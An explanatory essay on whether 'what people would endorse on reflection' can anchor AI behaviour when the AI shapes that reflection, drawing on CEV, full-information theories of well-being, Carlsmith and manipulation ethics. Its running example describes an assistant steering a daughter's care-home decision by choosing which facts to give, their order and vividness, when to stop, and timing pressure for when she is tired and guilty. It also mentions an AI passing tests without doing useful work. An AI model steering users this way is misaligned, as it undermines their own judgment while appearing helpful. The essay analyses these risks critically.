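# Reflective Endorsement as a Standard for AI Behaviour When AI Shapes the Reflection

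## What it means to anchor an AI to what people would endorse on reflection

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a view, value or action after thinking it through. It is one candidate for what AI systems should aim at in AI alignment, the field that tries to make these systems act as people intend. An AI built on this standard would aim for what its users would endorse after reflection, even when that differs from what they ask for or like in the moment. The idea goes back at least to 2004, and versions of it now appear in documents where Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, describe how their models should behave.

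An anchor here is a standard for AI behaviour that the AI's own influence does not change. It is not clear that reflective endorsement can be one, because many people now do their thinking with an AI assistant. The assistant looks up the facts, lays out the options and words the considerations, so it influences the judgment that people then use to evaluate it.

### Why not just give people what they want?

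Taking people at their word fails for ordinary reasons, one of which is that requests leave things out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, gives the case of a programmer who asks Claude to edit some code so that the tests don't fail. A model could satisfy the literal request by writing code that recognises the tests, passes them and does nothing else useful. People also ask for things because they have a fact wrong or are angry, and some of the things they want conflict with others.

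In-the-moment approval (a thumbs-up, a good rating, a user who comes back tomorrow) picks up some of what the words miss, but it rewards whatever pleases people. A pleasant wrong answer scores the same as a pleasant right one, and higher than an unpleasant right one. Askell and colleagues say something similar about media built to hold attention, that it is easy to make a technology that serves people's short-term interest at the expense of their long-term interest.

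If an AI is to do what is actually good for people, whatever they say, somebody has to decide what is good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives this as a reason for having the company's models follow a chain of command. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

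Reflection seems to offer a middle way between the two. It corrects haste, ignorance and forgetfulness using the person's own values, so no company has to supply any. For the user who would regret an angry email, the correction is her own judgment an hour later. This is most of the proposal's appeal, and it depends on the correction really coming from her.

### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

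"What people would endorse on reflection" has two readings, and a good deal turns on which one somebody has in mind.

Actual endorsement is what people say they endorse after thinking about it. Anyone can observe it by waiting a week and asking them. It is also as fallible as their thinking, since they may have been tired, short of time, or wrong about the price.

Hypothetical endorsement is what people would say under ideal conditions, such as having all the relevant facts, as much time as they liked and no mistakes in their reasoning. This set of conditions is called the idealization procedure, and different sets can give different answers. Philosophers have built theories of a person's good on the condition of having all the relevant facts. Nobody can observe hypothetical endorsement, so an AI that acts on it is acting on its own prediction of what people would say.

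The hypothetical reading is much easier to defend, since few people would object to getting what they would want with full information and a clear head. But the actual reading is much easier to measure, so it is tempting to justify the standard with the hypothetical reading and then check it with the actual one. This is hard to avoid entirely, because the best evidence about what people would say after ideal thinking is usually what they say after ordinary thinking. Anything that distorts their ordinary thinking therefore distorts the estimate too.

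### The circle

A woman's father is 83, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She could move him into her house, pay carers to visit his flat, or find him a place in a care home. She isn't sure which is right or what she owes him. Over a couple of weeks, she talks it through with an AI assistant. It compares prices, explains what each kind of care covers and asks how each would affect her job and marriage. It also suggests that being a good daughter is different from being his nurse, which resonates with her. She chooses the care home. When a friend asks about it a month later, she says that she thought hard, stands by the decision and found the assistant a great help.

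If reflective endorsement is the standard, her answer seems to show that the assistant behaved well. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI supplies material: facts, options, questions, a way of putting things.
2. She reflects on that material.
3. She endorses a conclusion, and the help that led her to it.
4. Her endorsement certifies the AI's conduct.

But the conduct being judged is what the AI did in step 1, which helped to produce the endorsement. Suppose the assistant had instead emphasised loneliness in care homes and the years her father spent looking after her. She might have taken him in and endorsed that decision just as sincerely. The assistant would have met the standard equally well after steering her the other way, and it need not have lied in either case. Manufactured endorsement is sincere approval produced by an influence that the person did not notice or would have rejected.

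Her approval can still be informative. Her brother, her doctor and the care home's brochure influence her too, and nobody concludes that she can't judge them. Her approval is evidence of good help to the extent that bad help would have made her less likely to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in her position approve 90% of the time after fair help and 30% of the time after slanted help. By Bayes' rule, her approval then multiplies the odds that the help was fair by three. If the slanting is skilful enough that 85% approve of it, the multiplier drops to about 1.06, and her approval is almost no evidence either way. The circularity is therefore a matter of degree, and its severity depends largely on how often people approve of help that steered them, which experiments can measure.

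The problem remains under the hypothetical reading. An assistant that aims at what she would endorse with full information and unlimited time has to guess what that is, and its guess shapes what it tells her. If she then reaches the conclusion it predicted, her agreement seems to confirm the guess, even though the assistant helped bring that agreement about.

### Who has proposed it, and who uses it

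The best-known hypothetical version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI acting for humanity as a whole would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. In the simplest case, a man picks box A hoping for a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He would choose box B if he knew, so the AI should give him box B. In harder cases, the extrapolation might come out differently from one run to the next (which Yudkowsky called "spread"), a person's wishes might contradict each other ("muddle"), or the result might be very hard to explain to the person as she is now ("distance"). The daughter's case certainly involves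 muddle. It may also involve spread, and if where she ends up depends on which consideration she meets first, an AI has no single answer to predict. In this scheme, the reflection also happens in the AI's calculations rather than in people's own thinking.

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a 2022 study, surveyed roughly 1,000 workers in the United States through the recruitment platform Positly. Respondents disagreed sharply on questions such as whether abortion is immoral. A substantial fraction also said their view would not change even if they changed their minds about something that seems relevant to it, such as whether the fetus is conscious. This suggests that better information may not bring people together, although it shows only what people predict about themselves. Yet respondents generally favoured letting society settle policy through a reflective process, whether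 that meant democratic decision-making, experts arguing in good faith or a long period of thought. They remained favourable when asked to assume that the process would reach the opposite of their own view on abortion.

The same researchers then designed a second survey to overturn this result, and partly succeeded. Support weakened when, for example, the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's. Later surveys in the series gave mixed results about AI. In one, people preferred an AI that did what its users would do after thinking for a very long time to one that acted on its users' current values, and they ranked an AI that followed its maker's wishes last. In another, the general approval of reflection did not hold when the decision-makers were smart, benevolent AIs. These are quick answers to a questionnaire, so they show whether people approve of reflection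 now, not whether they would still approve after reflecting on it. Still, the exceptions show that people like reflection in the abstract but become warier once they hear who will be running it.

The companies use the idea more narrowly than the phrase suggests. In the January 2026 text of the constitution, Askell and colleagues apply it to dependence on Claude, which they accept if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Claude can write code for a user who doesn't want to learn to write it, but the answer changes if the user has said they want to get better at programming. This is the hypothetical reading, applied only to reliance. A similar test appears in the constitution's definition of deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to "and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

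Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a model talks with a great many people at once. Claude might give the line about daughters and nurses to every family with the same problem. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (Anthropic, 2026) examines the broader worry that AI undermines people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often this happens, and reported that the potential for it appears to be increasing.

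In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. One of the five values in the new text is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

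*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the OpenAI passage that matters most here. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. GPT, its name for the model, should consider how users might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked or to a chance to think more carefully. It can raise such points, as with the angry email, and help the user reflect. It must not treat its prediction of where the user will end up as "a decision the user has already made".

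So OpenAI treats the two readings differently. Predicted endorsement is a reason for the model to speak up, but only an actual decision is a reason to act. An assistant that expects the daughter to eventually accept the care home may raise the considerations that favour it, but it may not book the room. This rule is sensible and addresses the problem of an AI that overrides people for their own good, but it doesn't address the circle, because raising considerations is step 1.

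Another default in the new Spec does bear on step 1. Newsroom America reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks for a particular perspective, and that it should not infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. It is unclear how far this helps in a case like the daughter's. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and give little guidance where the choice is difficult. The same complaint applies to the angry email, since nearly everyone agrees about sleeping on it. The models also do not reliably behave as the documents describe. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

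### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Every endorsement is influenced by something, so the standard needs a way to tell which influences invalidate an endorsement. Three everyday words roughly mark this distinction.

The assistant informs the daughter when it tells her what the care home charges and how much of that her father's pension would cover. This gives her more facts to consider, and she decides how to weigh them.

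The AI persuades her when it argues that the care home is the better choice and gives its reasons. It is now aiming at a conclusion, but it does so openly and she can argue back. This is not underhanded in itself, and good friends do it often. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and also with appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

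They define manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Suppose the assistant's records of earlier conversations show that she gives way when she is tired and feeling guilty, so it waits until midnight to mention that the home has one room left. Even if this is true, the assistant is at fault because it relies on her tiredness and guilt to persuade her.

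That example also shows why checking whether each sentence is true won't separate information, persuasion and manipulation. "Your father would hate it there" is information if he has told the assistant so, and persuasion if it is a premise she is free to dispute. It is manipulation if the assistant says it to stop her thinking just as she begins to lean the other way. She may not be able to tell which of these happened. She can check the price of a room against the home's published rates, but she has no similar way to check a claim about what she owes her father.

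## Defining a person's good by an informed self, when an AI does the informing

The daughter can check the price of a room but not a claim about what she owes her father, so it would help if more of her problem came down to facts. Full-information accounts offer something close to this by defining a person's good as what they would want, or want for themselves, if fully informed. An assistant that followed such an account would have the fairly simple job of supplying facts, correcting mistakes and letting her decide what she wants.

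Philosophers developed these accounts long before AI assistants existed, and they mostly assumed that the informed person has the facts, without considering how the person got them. Critics have been attacking that assumption since the late 1980s, and several of their objections concern decisions that an AI now has to make whenever it informs somebody.

### How the account developed

These accounts belong to subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's own desires. But people desire things that turn out badly for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible. People also fail to desire things that would be good for them, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to.

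In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defined the desirable as what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation, knowing the relevant facts. Rawls added that people should keep deliberating only while the likely improvement in the plan is worth the effort.

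In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings all the relevant available information to mind, with ideal vividness and at an appropriate time. The desires that survive are the rational ones, and the person's good consists in satisfying them. Brandt wanted this reflection to be value-free, with no evaluative language and no influence from the speaker's prestige. The assistant's remark that being a good daughter is different from being a nurse would fail that condition.

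Most later writers discuss the version in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), which pairs an ordinary person, A, with a counterpart, A+. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition. Railton's companion article of the same year, quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his situation from a viewpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", with no cognitive error and no failure to pick suitable means to his ends. Philosophers call this imagined informed self an ideal advisor.

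Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless.

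The definition uses "want himself to want" rather than "want" because the informed self is in a different situation, so its desires for itself can be useless to the actual person. A+ has no desire for more information, because there is none left to get, but A may need some badly. A fully informed version of the daughter would see no point in visiting the care home, but the actual daughter should go and look at it. In a similar case from Shemmer, a labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and longs for a hard mathematical problem. That longing is little guide to a good life for the labourer. Asking the informed self for advice, with the actual person's circumstances held fixed, is meant to deal with both cases.

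For Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would give the advice. An AI's forecast of what the daughter would want therefore has no authority of its own, and is only as reliable as the AI's understanding of her constitution and circumstances. The definition also covers only what is good for her, which Railton distinguishes from what is morally right. It doesn't settle what she owes her father, or what is good for him, which would require consulting his own informed self.

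### Trouble with the informed self

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the ideal advisor is not a possible person. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review that shares its title with Rosati's article, explains the point by comparing two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever one she eats. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to choke off. The argument goes roughly like this:

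1. To compare two lives with full information, the advisor must appreciate each of them from the inside.
2. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate some lives.
3. Where two lives call for opposite sorts of person, the advisor would have to be able to become either.
4. Anyone that changeable has no settled character from which to prefer one life to the other.

The daughter faces a mild version of this. Three years of nursing her father might make her more patient or more bitter, and she would then judge the decision by standards she doesn't have today.

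Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the account as it stands. Norlin is less convinced, because Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. A fairly natural repair is to count a person as fully informed once she knows everything she is capable of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept that.

Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to the advisor if there were one. She held that something can be part of a person's good only if it connects with what that person cares about. But an advisor who understands everything may need feelings that the actual person lacks. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how this makes them feel, and with empathy may well want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, the advisor's wish may give her no reason to stop, just as a chocolate-hater gets no reason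 to order chocolate pie from the fact that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants it.

Defenders have answered this objection in two ways. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that a person's good must be something they can care about, and finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, stays closer to Rosati and counts a person's ideals as part of their motivation. The tactless friend may lack empathy and still wish she were kinder, which would give the advisor something to appeal to. Rosati herself was unsure how far the objection goes. According to Shemmer, she allowed that the informed viewpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek it out. The daughter came to the assistant wanting to do right by her father without wrecking her marriage, and advice that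 addresses both concerns has some authority for her.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) focuses on knowledge that comes only from experience. If the only way to know what a life is like is to live it, the advisor has to live, or somehow sample, every life open to the person. If the advisor remembers each life, the earlier ones change how the later ones feel. Sobel's example is that someone who has kissed many times can no longer experience a kiss as a first one. If the advisor instead forgets each life before starting the next, all the memories have to return at once at the end, and nobody knows what a person would prefer after that.

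*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks whether such objections also hold against Yudkowsky's own proposal when it is applied to one person. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is the right way to judge it. An addicted version of himself would think heroin an excellent idea, and he wouldn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI work out how his present values judge the experiences he might have. This is a good reply to the demand for first-hand experience, but it leaves a hard problem. A woman who has cared for her father for two years may say that she can't imagine having done anything else, and somebody has to decide whether she has learned something or merely adapted.

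In 1988, David Velleman argued against Brandt that the same facts can come to mind as a sentence, a picture or a memory, and that these can be equally accurate but affect desire differently. "All the facts" doesn't specify which form to use, so there may be no single thing that an informed person would want. Velleman also noted that a real mind would have to be altered to hold all the facts, and that different alterations might produce different desires. Don Loeb raised practical doubts in 1995, since learning enough would take lifetimes, and if the information is limited to the science of the day, a person's good would change whenever the science did.

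Railton anticipated some of this. If A+, imagining himself in A's place, finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several things are equally good for A, and Railton sees no difficulty in that. He also suggested that a big change in belief could come about as a series of small ones, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. That works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he called "a big 'if'". He thought it another big "if" whether the description of A+ settles everything A+ believes, and even then it would do so only "given a choice of language", which leaves room for Velleman's objection.

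### Why correct people's desires at all?

In 2005, David Enoch asked what justifies a subjectivist in correcting desires. Sobel quotes his example of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery before trusting the reading, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Subjectivists hold that desires determine what is good for people in much the same way, so when they insist on improving the desires, they seem to admit that there was an independent right answer.

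Enoch considers other justifications for appealing to informed desires. One is that they give more plausible results than actual desires, but he replies that one could design any number of theories to do that. Another is that people trust their desires more when they know more, but Enoch thinks this is because they take themselves to be tracking independent facts about value. He concedes that a theorist who openly sets out to revise the ordinary idea of value has a stronger position, and Sobel points out that many of the leading accounts were revisions of this kind.

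Sobel's answer is that a desire formed on a false picture isn't a desire for the thing as it is. The woman wants the marriage she imagines. Correcting her picture means matching it to what the marriage would be like, which is an independent fact but not a fact about value. He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream a taster likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, keep her about equally hungry and vary the order. They can run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers the result towards a favourite. They need no prior view about which flavour she ought to like.

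This seems to answer Enoch, provided that the correction delivers an accurate forecast. Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't deliver one, and his earlier work gave reasons to think that no accurate forecast is possible for some lives.

Enoch's watch analogy also applies to the circularity in the daughter's case. If her good is defined by what she would endorse, an assistant that shapes her endorsement can also change what counts as good for her, as if setting a watch also set the time. The ice-cream test avoids this problem because the testers don't influence the answer.

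### Four choices the assistant has to make

There are two ways to put an AI into this theory. The AI can inform a simulation of the person, as in Yudkowsky's comment about the diamond in box B. The system he describes models how a person decides, replaces the person's knowledge of the world with its own and runs the model again. Or the AI can inform the actual person, as the daughter's assistant does by telling her facts and waiting. The daughter learns these in conversation over a couple of weeks, rather than all at once like A+, so her assistant has to settle several questions that the theory could leave open.

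The assistant has to choose which facts to give her. Even on Norlin's repair, which requires only facts she is capable of knowing, there are far too many to include. It could tell her about staff turnover at the home, how often people who have fallen twice fall again, what live-in care tends to do to a marriage, or what the nearest day centre offers. Rosati's worry about how much one mind can hold becomes a practical question about what to leave out. Railton proposes full information as a remedy for a person who suspects that a few salient features of an option have captivated them, but partial information can cause the same problem. The most important fact may also be one the assistant doesn't have, such as what her father said about such homes last year. In that case, the best it can do is suggest that she ask him.

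The order in which someone learns the facts can also matter. It hardly matters for Lonnie, since one fact about dehydration settles the question whenever he hears it. But if the daughter hears the price of the care home first, she may take everything else as a reason for or against spending the money. If she first spends an evening remembering the years her father looked after her, the same price may look like the cost of getting rid of him. Railton's big "if" is now a question about her, and she can't settle it by starting again, because she can't learn the same facts for the first time twice.

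The assistant has to choose how vividly to put things. It can give the rate of falls at the home as a percentage, or it can describe an old man on a bathroom floor waiting for the night carer. Both can be accurate, but the percentage alone may leave her under-informed, because Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all required information that a person can feel. But Miyazono, discussing Neil Sinhababu, sets out the claim that a desire has stronger effects the more vividly someone pictures the things they associate with its object. If so, an assistant could shift the decision by describing the bathroom floor in detail and mentioning her own broken nights only in passing. It could try to make everything equally vivid, but Velleman's objection applies here, because there is no common scale for a fall, a lonely afternoon and a strained marriage.

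An assistant can substantially influence a decision by choosing when to stop presenting considerations. Suppose there are nine considerations, each independently as likely to favour the care home as to favour taking her father in, and she goes with the majority. If the assistant always works through all nine, she chooses the care home half the time. If it stops as soon as the care home is ahead, perhaps by asking whether she feels ready to decide, and otherwise continues to the end, she chooses the care home about 75% of the time. This happens even though every consideration is true and the assistant hasn't picked any of them for the option they favour.

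Reflecting indefinitely isn't safe either. Each round may change what she cares about as well as what she knows, and after six months her conclusions may mean little to the person she was when she first asked. Rosati worried about this situation. Rawls's rule, to stop when more thought isn't worth the effort, is sensible, but applying it requires judging how much better the decision could get, and the assistant may make that judgment.

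A developer would have to do more than tell the assistant to make all these choices in whatever way is best for her. Shemmer identifies the problem in the case of an informed self, which needs some standard for adapting its own desires to the actual person's situation. It is natural to require that the informed self be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote the person's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. A benevolent assistant has the same problem, because it needs some idea of her good before it can choose the information meant to reveal it.

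Shemmer considers a more modest condition, that the person could reasonably accept the advice, if only because someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification. His example is an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. The condition would rule out some steering, because she could not reasonably accept the assistant's ending with the bathroom floor if its only explanation was that it expected her to give in. It wouldn't rule out much else, since with enough effort an assistant can find a respectable reason for almost any order of topics.

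### What was already wrong, and what AI adds

Most of these problems would arise without AI. Her brother also chooses which facts to tell her and in what order, dwells on the ones that upset him, and stops when he has persuaded her. If there is no single answer to what she would want with full information, that was true before she opened the app. The theory also omits what she owes her father, whether or not an AI informs her.

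The theory also works well on many questions, and on these an AI informant is simply useful. Suppose her father's falls come from a blood pressure tablet that makes him dizzy when he stands up. The assistant suggests asking the doctor about it, the doctor changes the dose and the falls stop. As in Lonnie's case, one fact settles what to do, and any honest wording of it would lead to the same choice. She also learns within weeks whether the advice was right. She can't check the choice between the care home and her spare room in this way, because she will live through only one of them.

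Railton noticed that informing a person may "perturb his psychology", changing the desires it was meant to reveal. Even sampling people's preferences, or getting them to reflect, tends to do this. He thought it called for a "perturbation theory" and some caution. That is reasonable when the source of the information has no stake in the result, because the disturbances may well push the person's desires in different directions. But if training has rewarded an AI assistant for users' approval, or if the assistant has already predicted that a user will choose a care home, its disturbances could all push in the same direction. More information from the same assistant wouldn't correct that.

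The assistant can also adjust to how she reacts to each fact before it picks the next one, whereas a brochure is the same for everyone and her brother loses patience. It makes all four choices itself, which would otherwise be split among several people with different aims. She also knows what her brother wants and can take that into account.

The ice-cream test suggests that a better arrangement would need untainted reflection, meaning reflection whose result does not depend on what the party supplying the material wants the person to conclude. An assistant could get closer to this by fixing the list of considerations before it knows which way the person leans, shuffling them, and announcing in advance when it will stop. But this would make the assistant less useful, because much of its value lies in following up what the person says, and a shuffled list can't do that. Shuffling also doesn't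 remove the influence of wording, because the assistant still has to choose how to phrase each item.

AI makes one part of the problem easier to study. Railton could only flag the assumption that order doesn't matter, but a company whose assistant talks to thousands of families in this position could randomize the order in which it raises topics and compare the families' decisions. If the proportion choosing each option were the same across orders, that would be some reassurance about questions of this kind. If the proportions were very different, a family's sincere endorsement would partly reflect which topic the assistant raised first.

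## Telling insight from manipulation when values have no outside check

Suppose the company runs this experiment and finds that families who hear about prices first choose the care home far more often than families who start with their memories. The company now knows that its assistant influences the decision, but not which families the assistant has led astray. Hearing the prices first may have helped people think clearly, or it may have distracted them from what they care about most.

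If the question were factual, the company could look up the answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a fiery orator called Bob who convinces a listener that two plus two is five. She can check this by putting two pebbles next to two more and counting them, and the result doesn't depend on how well Bob speaks. But if he convinces her that loyalty to family matters more than fairness to strangers, there may be no such check. She can check any facts he used, which is worth doing because many disputes about values turn out to rest on facts. Once the facts are right, she can consult only her own attitudes, which Bob has just changed.

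### Which changes count as seeing more clearly?

Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped to write Anthropic's constitution, was examining idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some idealization procedure. This is broader than a full-information account, since it covers everything a person should value and not only their own good. Besides facts, the procedure can add things such as empathy, willpower or consistency. Carlsmith had treated the view as his best guess, but doubted that anyone could say which procedure was right.

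The difficulty doesn't arise for a simple enough machine. Carlsmith describes Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in the part of its software that fixes its goals. They can make Clippy better informed and check that this line hasn't changed. People have no such line. Their desires, beliefs and habits are mixed together, and the procedure has to determine what their values are. Nobody can require it to leave those values as they were, because on this view a person's values are whatever the procedure produces. But a person also has values after a blow to the head, so anyone who holds this view needs a way to tell good procedures from bad ones.

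Carlsmith tests this with several cases. In one, he imagines a version of himself with full information, which might take a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, filled with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says this something is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe also says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if his mind were enlarged in the same way, but he can't tell whether that would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

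In a more ordinary case, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would say it had shown her a better way to live, but to her now it looks like brainwashing.

Carlsmith also considers machines that give people blissful experiences. People who spend time in them come to regard this bliss as the highest good because their brains receive such strong reward signals, but travel, good food and love also work through reward signals. The users may have an addiction that they happen to endorse, or they may have discovered how good the experience is.

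### Three ways to choose the procedure

One option is to find a procedure that is right for everybody, whatever they think of it. Full information is the most promising candidate. It works well for Alfred, who loves a puppy called Doggo without knowing that Doggo is an unconscious robot built by aliens. Alfred wants to make a puppy happy and is wrong only about how to do it, so learning the facts would correct his mistake. But Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. She could know everything relevant about the co-worker and herself and still not know which desire should give way. Carlsmith follows the philosopher David Hume in arguing that if people can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they already have, they can't do it from all the facts either.

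The procedure could include further conditions, such as vivid imagination or calm reflection. These would settle more questions, but each needs its own justification. No fact explains why people should trust what they want when calm over what they want when emotional.

Another option is to use people's actual attitudes to determine which version of them counts. Harriet would rather be someone without the spite, so the version without it counts. Carlsmith finds several problems with this. People can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about everything else, like a group that decides to choose a voting system by using the best one, when its members disagree about which is best. It is also unclear why Harriet's wish to lose her spite should outrank the spite, when both are desires. And if people's views about how to reflect settle the matter, those views can never be mistaken, even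 when someone favours a way of thinking that locks in their childhood beliefs before they hear anything against them.

An AI assistant makes this option even less secure, because it can influence how people like to think as well as what they conclude. Someone who has talked through every decision with an assistant for three years may sincerely prefer to reflect that way.

Carlsmith objects that appealing to idealized attitudes is circular, because somebody still has to say what kind of reflection to use. The objection applies to the claim that the person who locks in childhood beliefs wouldn't choose that procedure after more reflection. Requiring only that people approve of a procedure after going through it is far too easy to satisfy. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will approve of the brainwashing, because he now believes it taught him how much paperclips matter. The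 daughter's approval is of the same kind when she tells her friend that the assistant was a great help.

More checking doesn't solve the problem of telling insight from manipulation. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop.

Carlsmith still thinks that some choices would be mistakes for him. Different procedures might lead to similar values, or at least to values that agree on a good deal. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely call those things mistakes. Where the idealized selves disagree, he thinks that none of them has any authority he doesn't give it. They are possible advisers, and choosing which to listen to is partly how a person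 creates their values. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

This seems right, and it supports OpenAI's rule that a model shouldn't treat a predicted decision as one the user has made. If the daughter's decision partly creates what she values, there may be nothing definite for the assistant to predict. But the conclusion depends heavily on the choice being hers, and it gives no way to tell when it is. An assistant that can influence her view of care homes can also influence which advisers she trusts.

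### Four tests of legitimate influence

If nobody can check the value a person ends up with, a natural alternative is to check how they reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys many accounts of what makes an influence manipulative. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, and some doubt that there is one. A rough test could still help a company decide how its assistant should talk to people.

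**Would the method have worked for any content?** If Bob's voice or some pattern of pixels could convince someone of anything, her conviction is very weak evidence for what she now believes. The assistant that waits until midnight fails this test, because the daughter would accept either option when she is tired and feeling guilty. A developer can run a version of the test by instructing the assistant to argue for the opposite conclusion and checking whether users accept that conclusion just as readily.

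But Carlsmith points out that people who love their home town would mostly have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of them think this discredits the attachment. The test also fails to flag the novel that creates egoists, because the novel's effect depends on its specific content. More fundamentally, we usually distrust a method that works for any content because it doesn't track the truth, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about values.

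**Would the person accept the influence if they knew about it?** *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, insists on an expensive treatment that he thinks would be futile and has no intention of giving her. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. Both figures are accurate, but she would be unhappy to learn why he chose that one. Anthropic's standard for deception is similar to this test.

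The test relies on acceptance because secrecy alone would be a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a teenager who nags for a new phone is hiding nothing, and that most guilt trips are easy to spot. People tend to object to these tactics, so acceptance is a better guide. But whether people accept an influence depends on when they are asked. A woman who has spent a month in the bliss machine can hear a full account of what the reward signals did to her priorities and still be grateful. Disclosure helps against influences that stop working once people understand them, as the doctor's wording probably would, but it helps much less when the influence also changes what people are willing to accept.

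One test is whether the influence goes through the person's reasoning, which is close to the constitution's definition of manipulation. The test correctly identifies manipulation when someone who wants to miss a play sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove so that they have to turn back. But it is too strict about other influences that seem acceptable, such as showing a smoker graphic pictures of diseased lungs, which may give him no new information, or appealing to the Golden Rule, which often relies on imagining how something would feel.

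Gorin argues that the test is also too lenient, because one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust. But he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She was right to accept each argument, yet if she read about the plan in his diary, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her all along. In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but argues persuasively for other popular policies in order to win. Those policies may even be correct.

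Gorin argues that manipulators can use good reasons, because they choose reasons for their effect and a good reason is sometimes the most effective one. An assistant that has learned to say whatever earns approval could do the same. It would give good arguments when its users reward them, and a transcript of those conversations would show nothing wrong.

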